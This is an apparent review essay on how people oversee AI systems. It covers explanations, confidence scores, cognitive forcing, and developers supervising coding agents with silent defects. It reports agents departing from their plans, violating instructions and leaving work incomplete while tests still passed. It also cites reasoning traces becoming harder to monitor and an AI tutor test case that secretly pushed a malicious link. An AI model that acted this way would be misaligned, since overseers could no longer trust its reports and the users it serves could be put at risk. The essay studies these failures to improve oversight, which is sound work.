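After seeing explanations, the online group felt that they understood the model better. Applying that understanding in the test did not lower either group's ratings of their understanding, but seeing the results did. Writing an explanation lowered ratings only in the group that had a researcher present. That group spent about 11 minutes writing, compared with under 7 for the online group. People who use an AI's explanations every day could therefore stay overconfident for a long time if nobody shows them where their predictions went wrong.

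The group with a researcher got 2.85 of the eight questions right on average and the online group 2.66, while guessing would give 1.86. Participants had learned only a little about the model. They all saw explanations before taking the test, so the study can't show how much the explanations contributed.

Rating the same thing repeatedly doesn't explain the final drop well, because the online group's ratings had barely moved in the two previous rounds. The overconfidence can't have come from seeing the system perform well in the past either, since nobody had used it before. Lack of effort probably accounts for some of the poor predictions, as the online group spent less than four minutes exploring the explanations. But it was more confident in its predictions than the other group, despite making larger errors.

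The final ratings may also have fallen too far. In six of the questions, people had to place the model's prediction in the right 20-point range, which is hard even for someone who knows which features matter most. Online participants tended to lower their ratings even after getting five of the eight questions right.

Six participants thought aloud as they worked. All six noticed that features interacted, but they often misjudged how much. Some formed rules from a few cases, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are a high risk", and missed that another feature also mattered.

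### Reading too much into an explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They showed 200 people four kinds of explanation for models that predicted medical risks. Each explanation came with two statements, only one of which could be judged from the explanation. For example, one chart showed how important each feature was overall, and one statement was that raising a person's body mass index and insulin would raise their predicted risk. The right answer was "cannot infer", because the chart didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

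People correctly judged 68 per cent of the statements that this chart could settle. They judged 85 per cent correctly with a diagram of how two features change the prediction. But they were also especially likely to read too much into these two explanations. They were best at recognizing the limits of counterfactual explanations, which show a small change to the case that would change the prediction. Even with these, only 39 per cent recognized that the explanation could not settle the statement, not far above the third expected from guessing among three answers.

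People who missed the limits were more confident than people who recognized them. Some of this difference may arise because people who are just unsure choose "cannot infer". Still, the result suggests that an explanation can mislead people because it is easy to understand.

Researchers have proposed ways to correct such mistakes. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) recommends pairing explanations based on what each one conveys and leaves open. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes a conversational tool that guides people away from conclusions an explanation doesn't support.

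### Explanations and perceived competence

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) gave AI systems a defect that explanations should have exposed. The systems answered questions about pictures, and the researchers sometimes removed the colour before the systems processed them. The 160 participants always saw the pictures in colour and did not know about the change. Half saw only the systems' answers, and the other half also saw a one-sentence explanation of each answer.

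The researchers used only questions that the systems answered correctly in colour and incorrectly without it. In one case, a system without colour information answered that a photograph showed fall, "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". It had probably guessed from the context that the trees were green, so the explanation hid its lack of colour information.

For these wrong answers, explanations raised every rating of the systems' abilities. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose from about 1.7 to 2.0 for overall competence, from 1.7 to 2.2 for recognizing colours, and from 2.2 to 2.8 for recognizing shapes. The higher rating for shapes may have been fair, because the systems could still detect shapes, but the higher rating for colours was a mistake. All these ratings are still low, since participants could see that the answers were wrong. People who need an AI because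 they don't know the answer can't check it this way.

Sieker and colleagues measured impressions, not reliance. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment on reliance by Bansal and colleagues, with more than 1,500 people. Those who saw explanations were more likely to accept the AI's decisions, even when they were incorrect.

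*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found a similar effect on felt understanding. People looked at charts explaining an AI's decisions, with or without accompanying text written by a language model. Those given the text felt they understood the AI better and said they trusted it more. A statistical analysis suggested that they trusted it more partly because they felt they understood it better. These self-reports don't show whether people became better at spotting errors.

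In *Not All Explanations Are Sought*, Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue that people can mistake a feeling of understanding for an ability to intervene. In their example, a forecasting system predicts a bad outcome that depends on things a person can't control, but the person keeps asking why, hoping to prevent it. The argument is plausible, but they offer no data for it.

Explanations don't always make people feel better informed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan task in which people who received counterfactual explanations understood the AI information on the screen less well than people who received none. A confusing explanation might prevent false confidence, but it is a poor way to do so.

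### When explanations reduce overreliance

The best case for explanations is that some make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain by checking. In their five studies, 731 people worked with a simulated AI to find the exit of a maze. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. The money people could earn by being right also affected how much they overrelied.

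Results may differ so much between tasks because only some explanations let people check the AI's answer. Someone who sees a suggested path through a maze can follow it and find out whether it runs into a wall. A feature attribution for a loan describes how the model reached its prediction. The lender can disagree with that reasoning, but the attribution gives no independent evidence about whether the borrower will repay.

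Explanations can also improve real understanding of a model. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared two kinds of counterfactual explanation with no explanation. One kind gave a single changed value that would lead to a different prediction, and the other gave a range of values. Only the ranges significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they demonstrated in it. A range covers more cases than a single value, so it probably helps people predict what the model will do next time. But greater demonstrated trust is an improvement only if the model is reliable enough to justify it, and it doesn't mean that people reject more wrong advice.

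### Confidence scores

A confidence score can show people which of an AI's answers to check, though it doesn't explain those answers. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles. After answering each puzzle, participants saw an AI's suggestion labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The AI was really a script that gave the right answer to half the puzzles. About a third of the studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) also used a simulated AI.

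Fregosi and colleagues called a label calibrated if the AI was confident and right or unconfident and wrong, and miscalibrated if it was confident and wrong or unconfident and right. Seeing the AI's suggestion raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on puzzles with calibrated labels, but by only 2 points on puzzles with miscalibrated labels.

Participants were more likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong suggestion when the AI seemed confident. Low-confidence labels helped them reject wrong advice but also made them more likely to reject correct advice.

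Of the 15 puzzles with a high- or low-confidence label, the label was calibrated on 8 and miscalibrated on 7. It was little better than chance at indicating whether the AI was right, but people still used it. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label was miscalibrated, because they resisted correct suggestions more often when it was. But every correct suggestion with a miscalibrated label was marked low confidence, so a simpler explanation is that people discounted those suggestions because of the low rating.

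A well-calibrated AI would not achieve the 20-point gain in practice. Calibration normally describes a set of predictions, but Fregosi and colleagues applied the word to single answers. An AI that reports 90 per cent confidence in 100 answers and gets 90 of them right is perfectly calibrated, but someone who accepts every high-confidence answer will also accept the 10 wrong ones.

Participants saw a label with every suggestion, so the study also can't show whether labels are better than no labels. The calibrated and miscalibrated labels came with different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so differences in puzzle difficulty may account for part of the gap.

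Earlier studies show a similar influence. Fregosi and colleagues report that a 2020 study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that people trusted an AI's recommendations more when its confidence was above 80 per cent and were more sceptical when it was below 60 per cent. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes improved people's accuracy. Such exaggeration could badly mislead people if the AI is wrong and they have no way to notice.

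A confidence score is useful only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried 19 ways of measuring the confidence of GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. On 306 questions about whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously, none separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones much better than chance. Recalibrating the scores can't fix this, because a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and reports 80 per cent confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

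### Warnings about limitations

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general warning with 418 people in the UK. Each person judged 15 predictions by an AI that looked for melanoma in pictures of skin lesions. The display always included a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, and one group saw no examples.

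People who received the warning rated individual predictions differently from people who saw no examples. The examples made little difference, and the two groups' overall trust in the AI did not differ significantly once the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust AI and a few other factors.

Ventura and colleagues also measured calibration by comparing people's ratings with six measures of the AI's performance. The warning made a significant difference in three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy, so its benefit depends on the performance measure. Participants only reported their judgments and never had to accept or reject a prediction, so it is unknown whether the warning would have helped them reject wrong ones.

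Calibration did not improve over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. They rated their understanding of the system at 5.65 out of 7 on average after the introduction and 5.62 after all 15 cases. Apparently, a few minutes of instruction was enough to make them feel they understood it.

The set of pictures that people saw explained about 31 per cent of the variation in how well their trust matched the AI's performance, while the introduction they received explained about 3 per cent. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people picked up on differences in the quality of the predictions. But some of this result is arithmetic. Someone who rates every prediction 70 will be 10 points off if the AI is right 80 per cent of the time and 20 points off if it is right half the time, without having noticed any difference in quality. The choice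 of pictures explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing an aid so that people have to think before they see or accept its advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three versions with 199 people. One required people to answer before seeing the advice, one made them wait for it, and one showed it only if they asked. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but they tended to dislike the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

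This is direct evidence that people get better at rejecting wrong advice, and most of the other measures lack such evidence. Ventura and colleagues add that cognitive forcing can improve the combined performance of people and AI. But designers may find it hard to keep a feature that users dislike, especially if the AI is usually right and the extra step seems like a waste of time.

Requiring people to answer before they see an AI's suggestion also leaves some overreliance. In Fregosi and colleagues' study, all participants had to solve each puzzle before seeing the AI's suggestion, and some still gave up correct answers when the AI gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Since no participants saw the suggestion first, the study doesn't show how much answering first reduced overreliance.

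Committing to an answer could also make people too reluctant to change it. Xu and colleagues noticed that people sometimes rejected correct AI suggestions about long texts, apparently because they had formed a strong opinion while reading. Their study did not require participants to record an answer first, so this is only a hint that cognitive forcing might reduce the use of good advice as well as bad advice.

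### Feedback on one's own ability

People decide whether to follow an AI partly by judging how likely they are to be right themselves. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) studied this in *Knowing About Knowing* by giving 249 people logical reasoning questions. Participants who overestimated their performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A supervisor who is overconfident about a task can therefore reject a good system. Overconfidence about understanding the system may have the opposite effect and lead the supervisor to accept its mistakes.

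A tutorial with feedback on people's own answers made their self-assessments more accurate. It also led to more appropriate reliance among people who had overestimated themselves, but it may have made reliance less appropriate among those who had underestimated themselves. The benefit came mainly from overconfident people using good advice more, so the result isn't evidence that feedback helps people reject wrong advice.

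In Chromik and colleagues' loan study, participants predicted the model's output rather than the right answer, so feedback had a different purpose. It lowered their confidence in their understanding of the model, and most felt that the procedure had helped them assess that understanding. Neither study tested both kinds of feedback, but the two could complement each other, because a loan officer needs to know how well they can judge a borrower and how well they can predict when the model will go wrong.

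### Displays of how the AI reasons

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and showing it to users might help them spot mistakes. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 559 people, who each solved ten problems in the style of the US law school admission test. One group saw only the AI's answer, another saw its full reasoning before the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning alongside the answer. People who saw summaries performed about as well as people who saw only the answer, even though they had more to inspect.

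He, Kuiper and Gadiraju also tried explanations that broke the logic of a question into units. These did not make people's self-assessments more accurate or their reliance more appropriate. Despite such null results, people may sometimes catch a mistake by reading an AI's reasoning, but a person who can't solve a problem may also struggle to find the faulty step in someone else's solution.

### Suggested answers to hard questions

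People most need to reject an AI's answers when the AI is likely to be wrong. Xu and colleagues therefore tested ways to help people answer the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The questions came from eight existing tests and covered subjects such as graduate-level science, long stories and deceptive behaviour by AI assistants. One group worked without help. A second saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation but no confidence score. A third saw each question split into smaller tasks and worked mainly on those where the model was unsure.

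People who saw suggested answers adopted one 77 per cent of the time when the model was right and 61 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The model was wrong on 76 of the 122 questions, so about 57 of every 100 adoptions occurred on questions that it had got wrong. But adopting a wrong suggestion does harm only if the person would otherwise have done better, and the comparison with people who had no help shows how often that was likely:

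| Help | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Smaller tasks | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The model's suggestions clearly helped people find right answers. On questions the model got wrong, people who saw its suggestions were right slightly more often than people without help, but the difference could be due to chance. Most people would have got these questions wrong anyway.

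Averages can hide harm on particular questions. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions that most people got right without help but most got wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. Only a few people answered each question, so some of these reversals probably happened by chance. After reading the questions, the researchers concluded that suggestions helped when they made checking easier, such as by pointing people to the relevant part of a long story. On tedious questions, people seemed to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut, which fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument about the effort of checking.

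The participants were not experts, so the results may not apply well to experts, such as chemists checking an AI's chemistry. In 45 per cent of the studies that *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews, the tasks also did not match the participants' expertise.

Splitting questions into smaller tasks worked well when the parts were independent, such as facts that people could look up separately. It failed completely on the questions about deceptive AI assistants, although there were at most ten of these questions from each of the three tests. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the conversation into ten tasks about gardening, including weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. None of the tasks asked whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, so a person could have answered all ten correctly and still missed the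 deception. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the whole conversation instead, with the suspicious passages highlighted.

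## Programmers supervising AI coding agents

A decision aid suggests an answer, while a coding agent does the work itself. A programmer describes a change, and the agent searches the existing code, edits files, runs commands and tests, reads any error messages and tries again. The programmer then has to decide whether to accept code that someone else wrote. They could read all of it, but agents produce so much that supervisors usually rely on a few partial views:

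| What the supervisor sees | What it can leave out |
|---|---|
| The agent's plan | Whether the agent followed it |
| The agent's summary | Mistakes the agent did not detect |
| Some of the code | Effects on code elsewhere |
| Test results | Requirements that no test covers |
| The running program | Cases the supervisor does not try |

### Shortcuts in everyday use

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers in mid-2025. Thirteen had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers set limits for the agent in advance, planned work with it and reviewed the results. They rarely watched it work, perhaps because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly.

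When they reviewed finished work, they used four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for its work, and checked the plan instead of the code.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, summaries and the agent's reasoning for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know well.

One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is good evidence only if the agents tend to make different mistakes. Checks that rely on the same source can agree and still be wrong, as happened on the Royal Majesty.

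How closely the developers checked code depended on the work. One read and approved every line of code that belonged to a larger system, while another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Their interviews can't measure how many mistakes the developers missed, but other studies have tested some of the assumptions behind the shortcuts.

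### Whether agents follow their plans

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs in which agents tried to fix bugs in real software. The standard instructions told the agent to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. Nothing enforced this plan, and how closely agents followed it depended on their language model. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug, for example, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least closely of the four models. Agents tended to follow the plan more closely in successful runs.

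A supervisor who assumes that an agent carried out every step of its plan may therefore think the agent wrote a test when it didn't. But these models are now old, and the researchers gave them a general routine to follow. Developers more often approve a plan that the agent wrote for a specific task, and an agent may follow such a plan more closely.

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies agent failures reported by users. In 11.5 per cent of these reports, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan it had agreed with the user, and in 13.0 per cent it violated explicit instructions. These are shares of reported problems, so they don't show how often agents behave this way. The reasoning that models write out as they work is becoming a less complete guide to what they do, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a report from the UK AI Security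 Institute.

### Feedback based on visible output

Developers who judge an agent's work by running the program can see that something is wrong without seeing why. Wang and Wang (2026) studied this in *The Observability Gap*, using an agent that wrote code to build a 3D scene of a house, trees and cars. A human evaluator saw only pictures of the scene and told the agent what was wrong. The agent succeeded only if every object was present, stood on the ground, had a plausible size and didn't overlap any other.

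The researchers tried three levels of detail in the instructions, with ten runs at each level, and none of the 30 runs succeeded. In one sequence, the agent's code treated the ground as an obstacle, so every place it tried for a tree counted as a collision. The search ran out of time, and the picture had no trees or cars. After the evaluator pointed out the missing objects, the agent rewrote the code and left the house out of the collision check. The trees and cars appeared, but some objects overlapped. When the evaluator pointed this out, the agent put everything back into the check, including the ground, and the original problem returned.

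The evaluator described each picture correctly, but a picture without trees doesn't reveal a mistake about the ground. When the researchers added one instruction to leave the ground out of the collision check, the agent succeeded within three rounds of feedback in all three tests.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers stopped the other groups after two rounds. The extra instruction also revealed the solution, so the result doesn't show that the evaluator would have found the mistake by reading the code. The most detailed instructions were partly to blame, since they told the agent to check for collisions with all objects in the scene. The study used one task, one evaluator and one family of models.

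*Asuka-Bench* (2026) describes two cases in which an agent built a web application with four defects and one round of brief feedback fixed three of them. In one case, a revenue dashboard, the remaining defect was in how it highlighted the break-even point, which required working out where profit changes sign.

### An experiment with silent defects

The most direct evidence on passing tests comes from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python were asked to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's first version was correct in two tasks. In two others it failed visibly, failing the provided checks and including a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but passed the checks.

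Participants could reread all the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The researchers had told them that the checks covered only basic functionality. Once the checks passed, participants decided for themselves when the work was finished.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured three kinds of oversight:

- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked the work. Participants rated their thoroughness and their confidence from 1 to 5.
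- Behavioural oversight is what people do to check it, such as reading code or running extra tests.
- Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39 per cent), excluding one task with no usable result. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at 4 or 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so the ratings were a poor guide to which programs were faulty. In the first half of the experiment, confidence averaged 4.30 when the defect was fixed and 4.12 when it was not. In the second half, the averages were 4.22 and 3.94.

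Success varied much more between tasks than confidence did:

| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Attendance | Dropped members who attended more than one class | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
| Waitlist | Kept a member's first listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
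| Tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different in the last step | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |

The tags defect most resembles the hidden links between subsystems in the ship and aircraft cases. The program merged the tags correctly but partly undid this when it sorted them, so someone who read only the merging step would have found nothing wrong. The other defects each broke a single rule within one short function. The experiment is therefore better evidence about incomplete checking than about misunderstood connections.

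Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The extra five minutes included time spent repairing the defect as well as looking for it. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the defect (62 per cent, against 43 per cent when they missed it), probably because they were reading or thinking.

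The six beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects, while the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so there is no sign that frequent use teaches people to catch the agents' mistakes.

### A check that could not have revealed the error

In the billing task, the program had to add up a member's approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The defective version ignored refunds as well. With invented amounts, three possible tests would give these totals:

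| Test | Correct program | Defective program |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $20 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

Only the third test exposes the defect. The second test is sensible because it checks a real requirement that a carelessly written program might break, but the correct and defective programs give the same total, so passing it is no evidence that the program handles refunds. A participant could repeat it with a hundred different amounts and learn nothing more about refunds.

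This kind of wasted check was common. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but many of their checks could not have exposed the defect. The 43 unfixed defects break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made a generic check, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" the code | 23 |
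| Tested a particular requirement, but not the one the program broke | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants fixed 51 per cent of silent defects in the second half, up from 28 per cent in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognized the defect more often. Between the halves, the researchers had shown them how their first three programs had done. One participant, who had expected to pass all three but failed one, suspected "a trap" and checked more thoroughly afterwards. Practice may also explain some of the improvement. Average confidence on tasks with silent defects hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

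A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) when the task came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 per cent) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the difference was barely significant (p = 0.046).

Overall, participants fixed about 40 per cent of silent defects, whether they met the silent defect before or after the visible failure in the same half. This comparison is also weak, because each participant went through the three conditions twice in the same order, so by the second half even those who met the silent defect first had already seen a visible failure.

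### Judging tests that an AI wrote

Agents can write tests too, but a programmer then has to judge whether the tests are right. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) studied how well 86 Python programmers judged assertions. An assertion is a line of code that states a condition, such as what a function should return, and raises an error if the condition is false. The programmers recognized 74 per cent of correct assertions as correct but only 49 per cent of incorrect ones as incorrect. Their confidence was roughly 4 out of 5 in both cases.

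They therefore accepted about 74 of every 100 correct assertions and 51 of every 100 incorrect ones. If half of all assertions were incorrect, as in the experiment, then

51 ÷ (74 + 51) ≈ 41 per cent

of the accepted ones would be incorrect. The share would be lower in everyday work if the AI is usually right.

Some assertions came with a plain-English comment explaining them, but even accurate comments did not significantly help. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions made people less accurate than complete comments did, and more confident than no comment did (4.25 against 3.99). This is close to the problem of partial understanding, because a true but incomplete description raised people's confidence without improving their judgment. More skilled programmers did no better, unlike in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

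### Overestimating their understanding or saving effort

A supervisor who accepts a silent defect may believe they understand the code, or may knowingly take the risk of barely checking it. Some people clearly take that risk knowingly. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users before running an experiment with different participants. One interviewee said that accepting unchecked work was "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another deliberately checked less when rushed. A participant in the experiment put in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

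Five of the 10 software practitioners interviewed for *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the change later or expected to inspect the result.

Skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 20 pieces of an agent's work has a silent defect, and that a five-minute check finds 60 per cent of them. If an undetected defect costs 30 minutes to repair later, the check saves an average of

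0.05 × 0.6 × 30 = 0.9 minutes,

which is less than it costs. If the defect costs ten hours, the check saves 18 minutes. Supervisors therefore need a reasonable idea of how common silent defects are and how much harm they do. Those who rarely discover one will probably underestimate how common they are.

Deliberate effort-saving doesn't fully explain the high confidence in the experiment. Participants had some idea of how much they had checked. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 on average when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points less thorough on the one they missed. Yet average confidence stayed close to 4 whether participants caught the defect or missed it. People seem to have noticed that they were checking less without concluding that the program was more likely to be wrong.

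They may have misjudged the checks rather than the code. One participant admitted to understanding the expected output but not all of the implementation, and accepted the code after running the tests. This person recognized the gap in their understanding but overestimated what a passing test proves. Dissanayake and colleagues asked how confident people were in the finished program, not how well they understood it, so the ratings can't show whether people overestimated their own understanding or trusted the agent or its tests too much.

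Other results point more towards people overestimating their understanding. Some participants had evidence of the defect in front of them but did not recognize it. In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, the incomplete comments raised confidence. Felder and colleagues cite an experiment by Perry and others in which people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code but rated it as more secure.

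Complacency could explain more of the missed defects than missing information or fatigue. Participants had all the requirements and knew that the checks were limited, and they did better in the second half, which makes fatigue unlikely. In the interviews, one user described checking an agent's work at first and then stopping "once I know it is doing a good job". Felder and colleagues also cite a long-term study in which developers who had seen more agent-written changes approved more of them and commented on them less. The agent in the experiment had no record of good work, as its first version was wrong in four of the six tasks, but participants may have trusted it because of their experience with other agents.

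### Reviewing the plan with the agent

Felder and colleagues tested a way to make developers review plans more actively. Their tool, WAYPOINT, has the agent write a plan that lists its assumptions and the evidence for them, the alternatives it rejected, and the tests for checking whether each stage is complete. The developer can comment on any part, reject an assumption or add a test. The agent then revises the plan and starts work only after the developer accepts it.

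Sixteen developers used WAYPOINT to plan one new feature for a bookmark manager and the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, two widely used coding agents, to plan another. None of them knew the program's code beforehand. Agents then carried out all 32 plans without further help:

| Measure | Ordinary plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for tests or evidence | 6 | 20 |
| Requests about what the software should do | 7 | 15 |
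| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Trust in the tool (1–5) | 3.25 | 3.81 |
| Willingness to let the agent carry out the plan (1–5) | 3.38 | 3.88 |
| Developers' accepted requests that the agent followed | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |

Developers asked for more tests and evidence with WAYPOINT, and 15 of the 16 said it gave them a better understanding of what the agent would do. But they did not score significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan, though a quiz that short with 16 people could easily miss a modest improvement. WAYPOINT clearly raised trust and willingness to proceed, but the evidence that it improved understanding is much weaker.

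The extra trust may have been partly justified, because agents followed more of the developers' requests with WAYPOINT. However, the tool also told agents to run each planned test and record the result, and those instructions may have contributed as much to the improvement as the developers' review. Six of the seven requests that agents failed to follow in the ordinary mode concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in small steps. The developers never saw the finished code and the researchers did not plant any defects, so the study doesn't show whether reviewing plans this way helps people catch mistakes.

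The study does include a good example of how little passing tests can prove. All 32 programs passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, but those tests did not cover the user interface. In one program, made in the ordinary mode, the agent stopped after writing the server code and left out the planned changes to the web and mobile apps.

### Other proposals

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that long use of agents wears down the skills needed to supervise them, much as Bainbridge argued about industrial operators. They want developers to make agents pause at important decisions, and employers to rotate supervisors, train them to recognize fatigue and help them keep their skills. This is a position paper, so it doesn't test whether these measures would help supervisors catch more defects.

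Before seeing the agent's code, supervisors could also write down a test that would expose a likely mistake, a form of cognitive forcing that none of these studies tried. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools could highlight requirements that no test covers. In the billing task, such a tool could have pointed participants to refunds.
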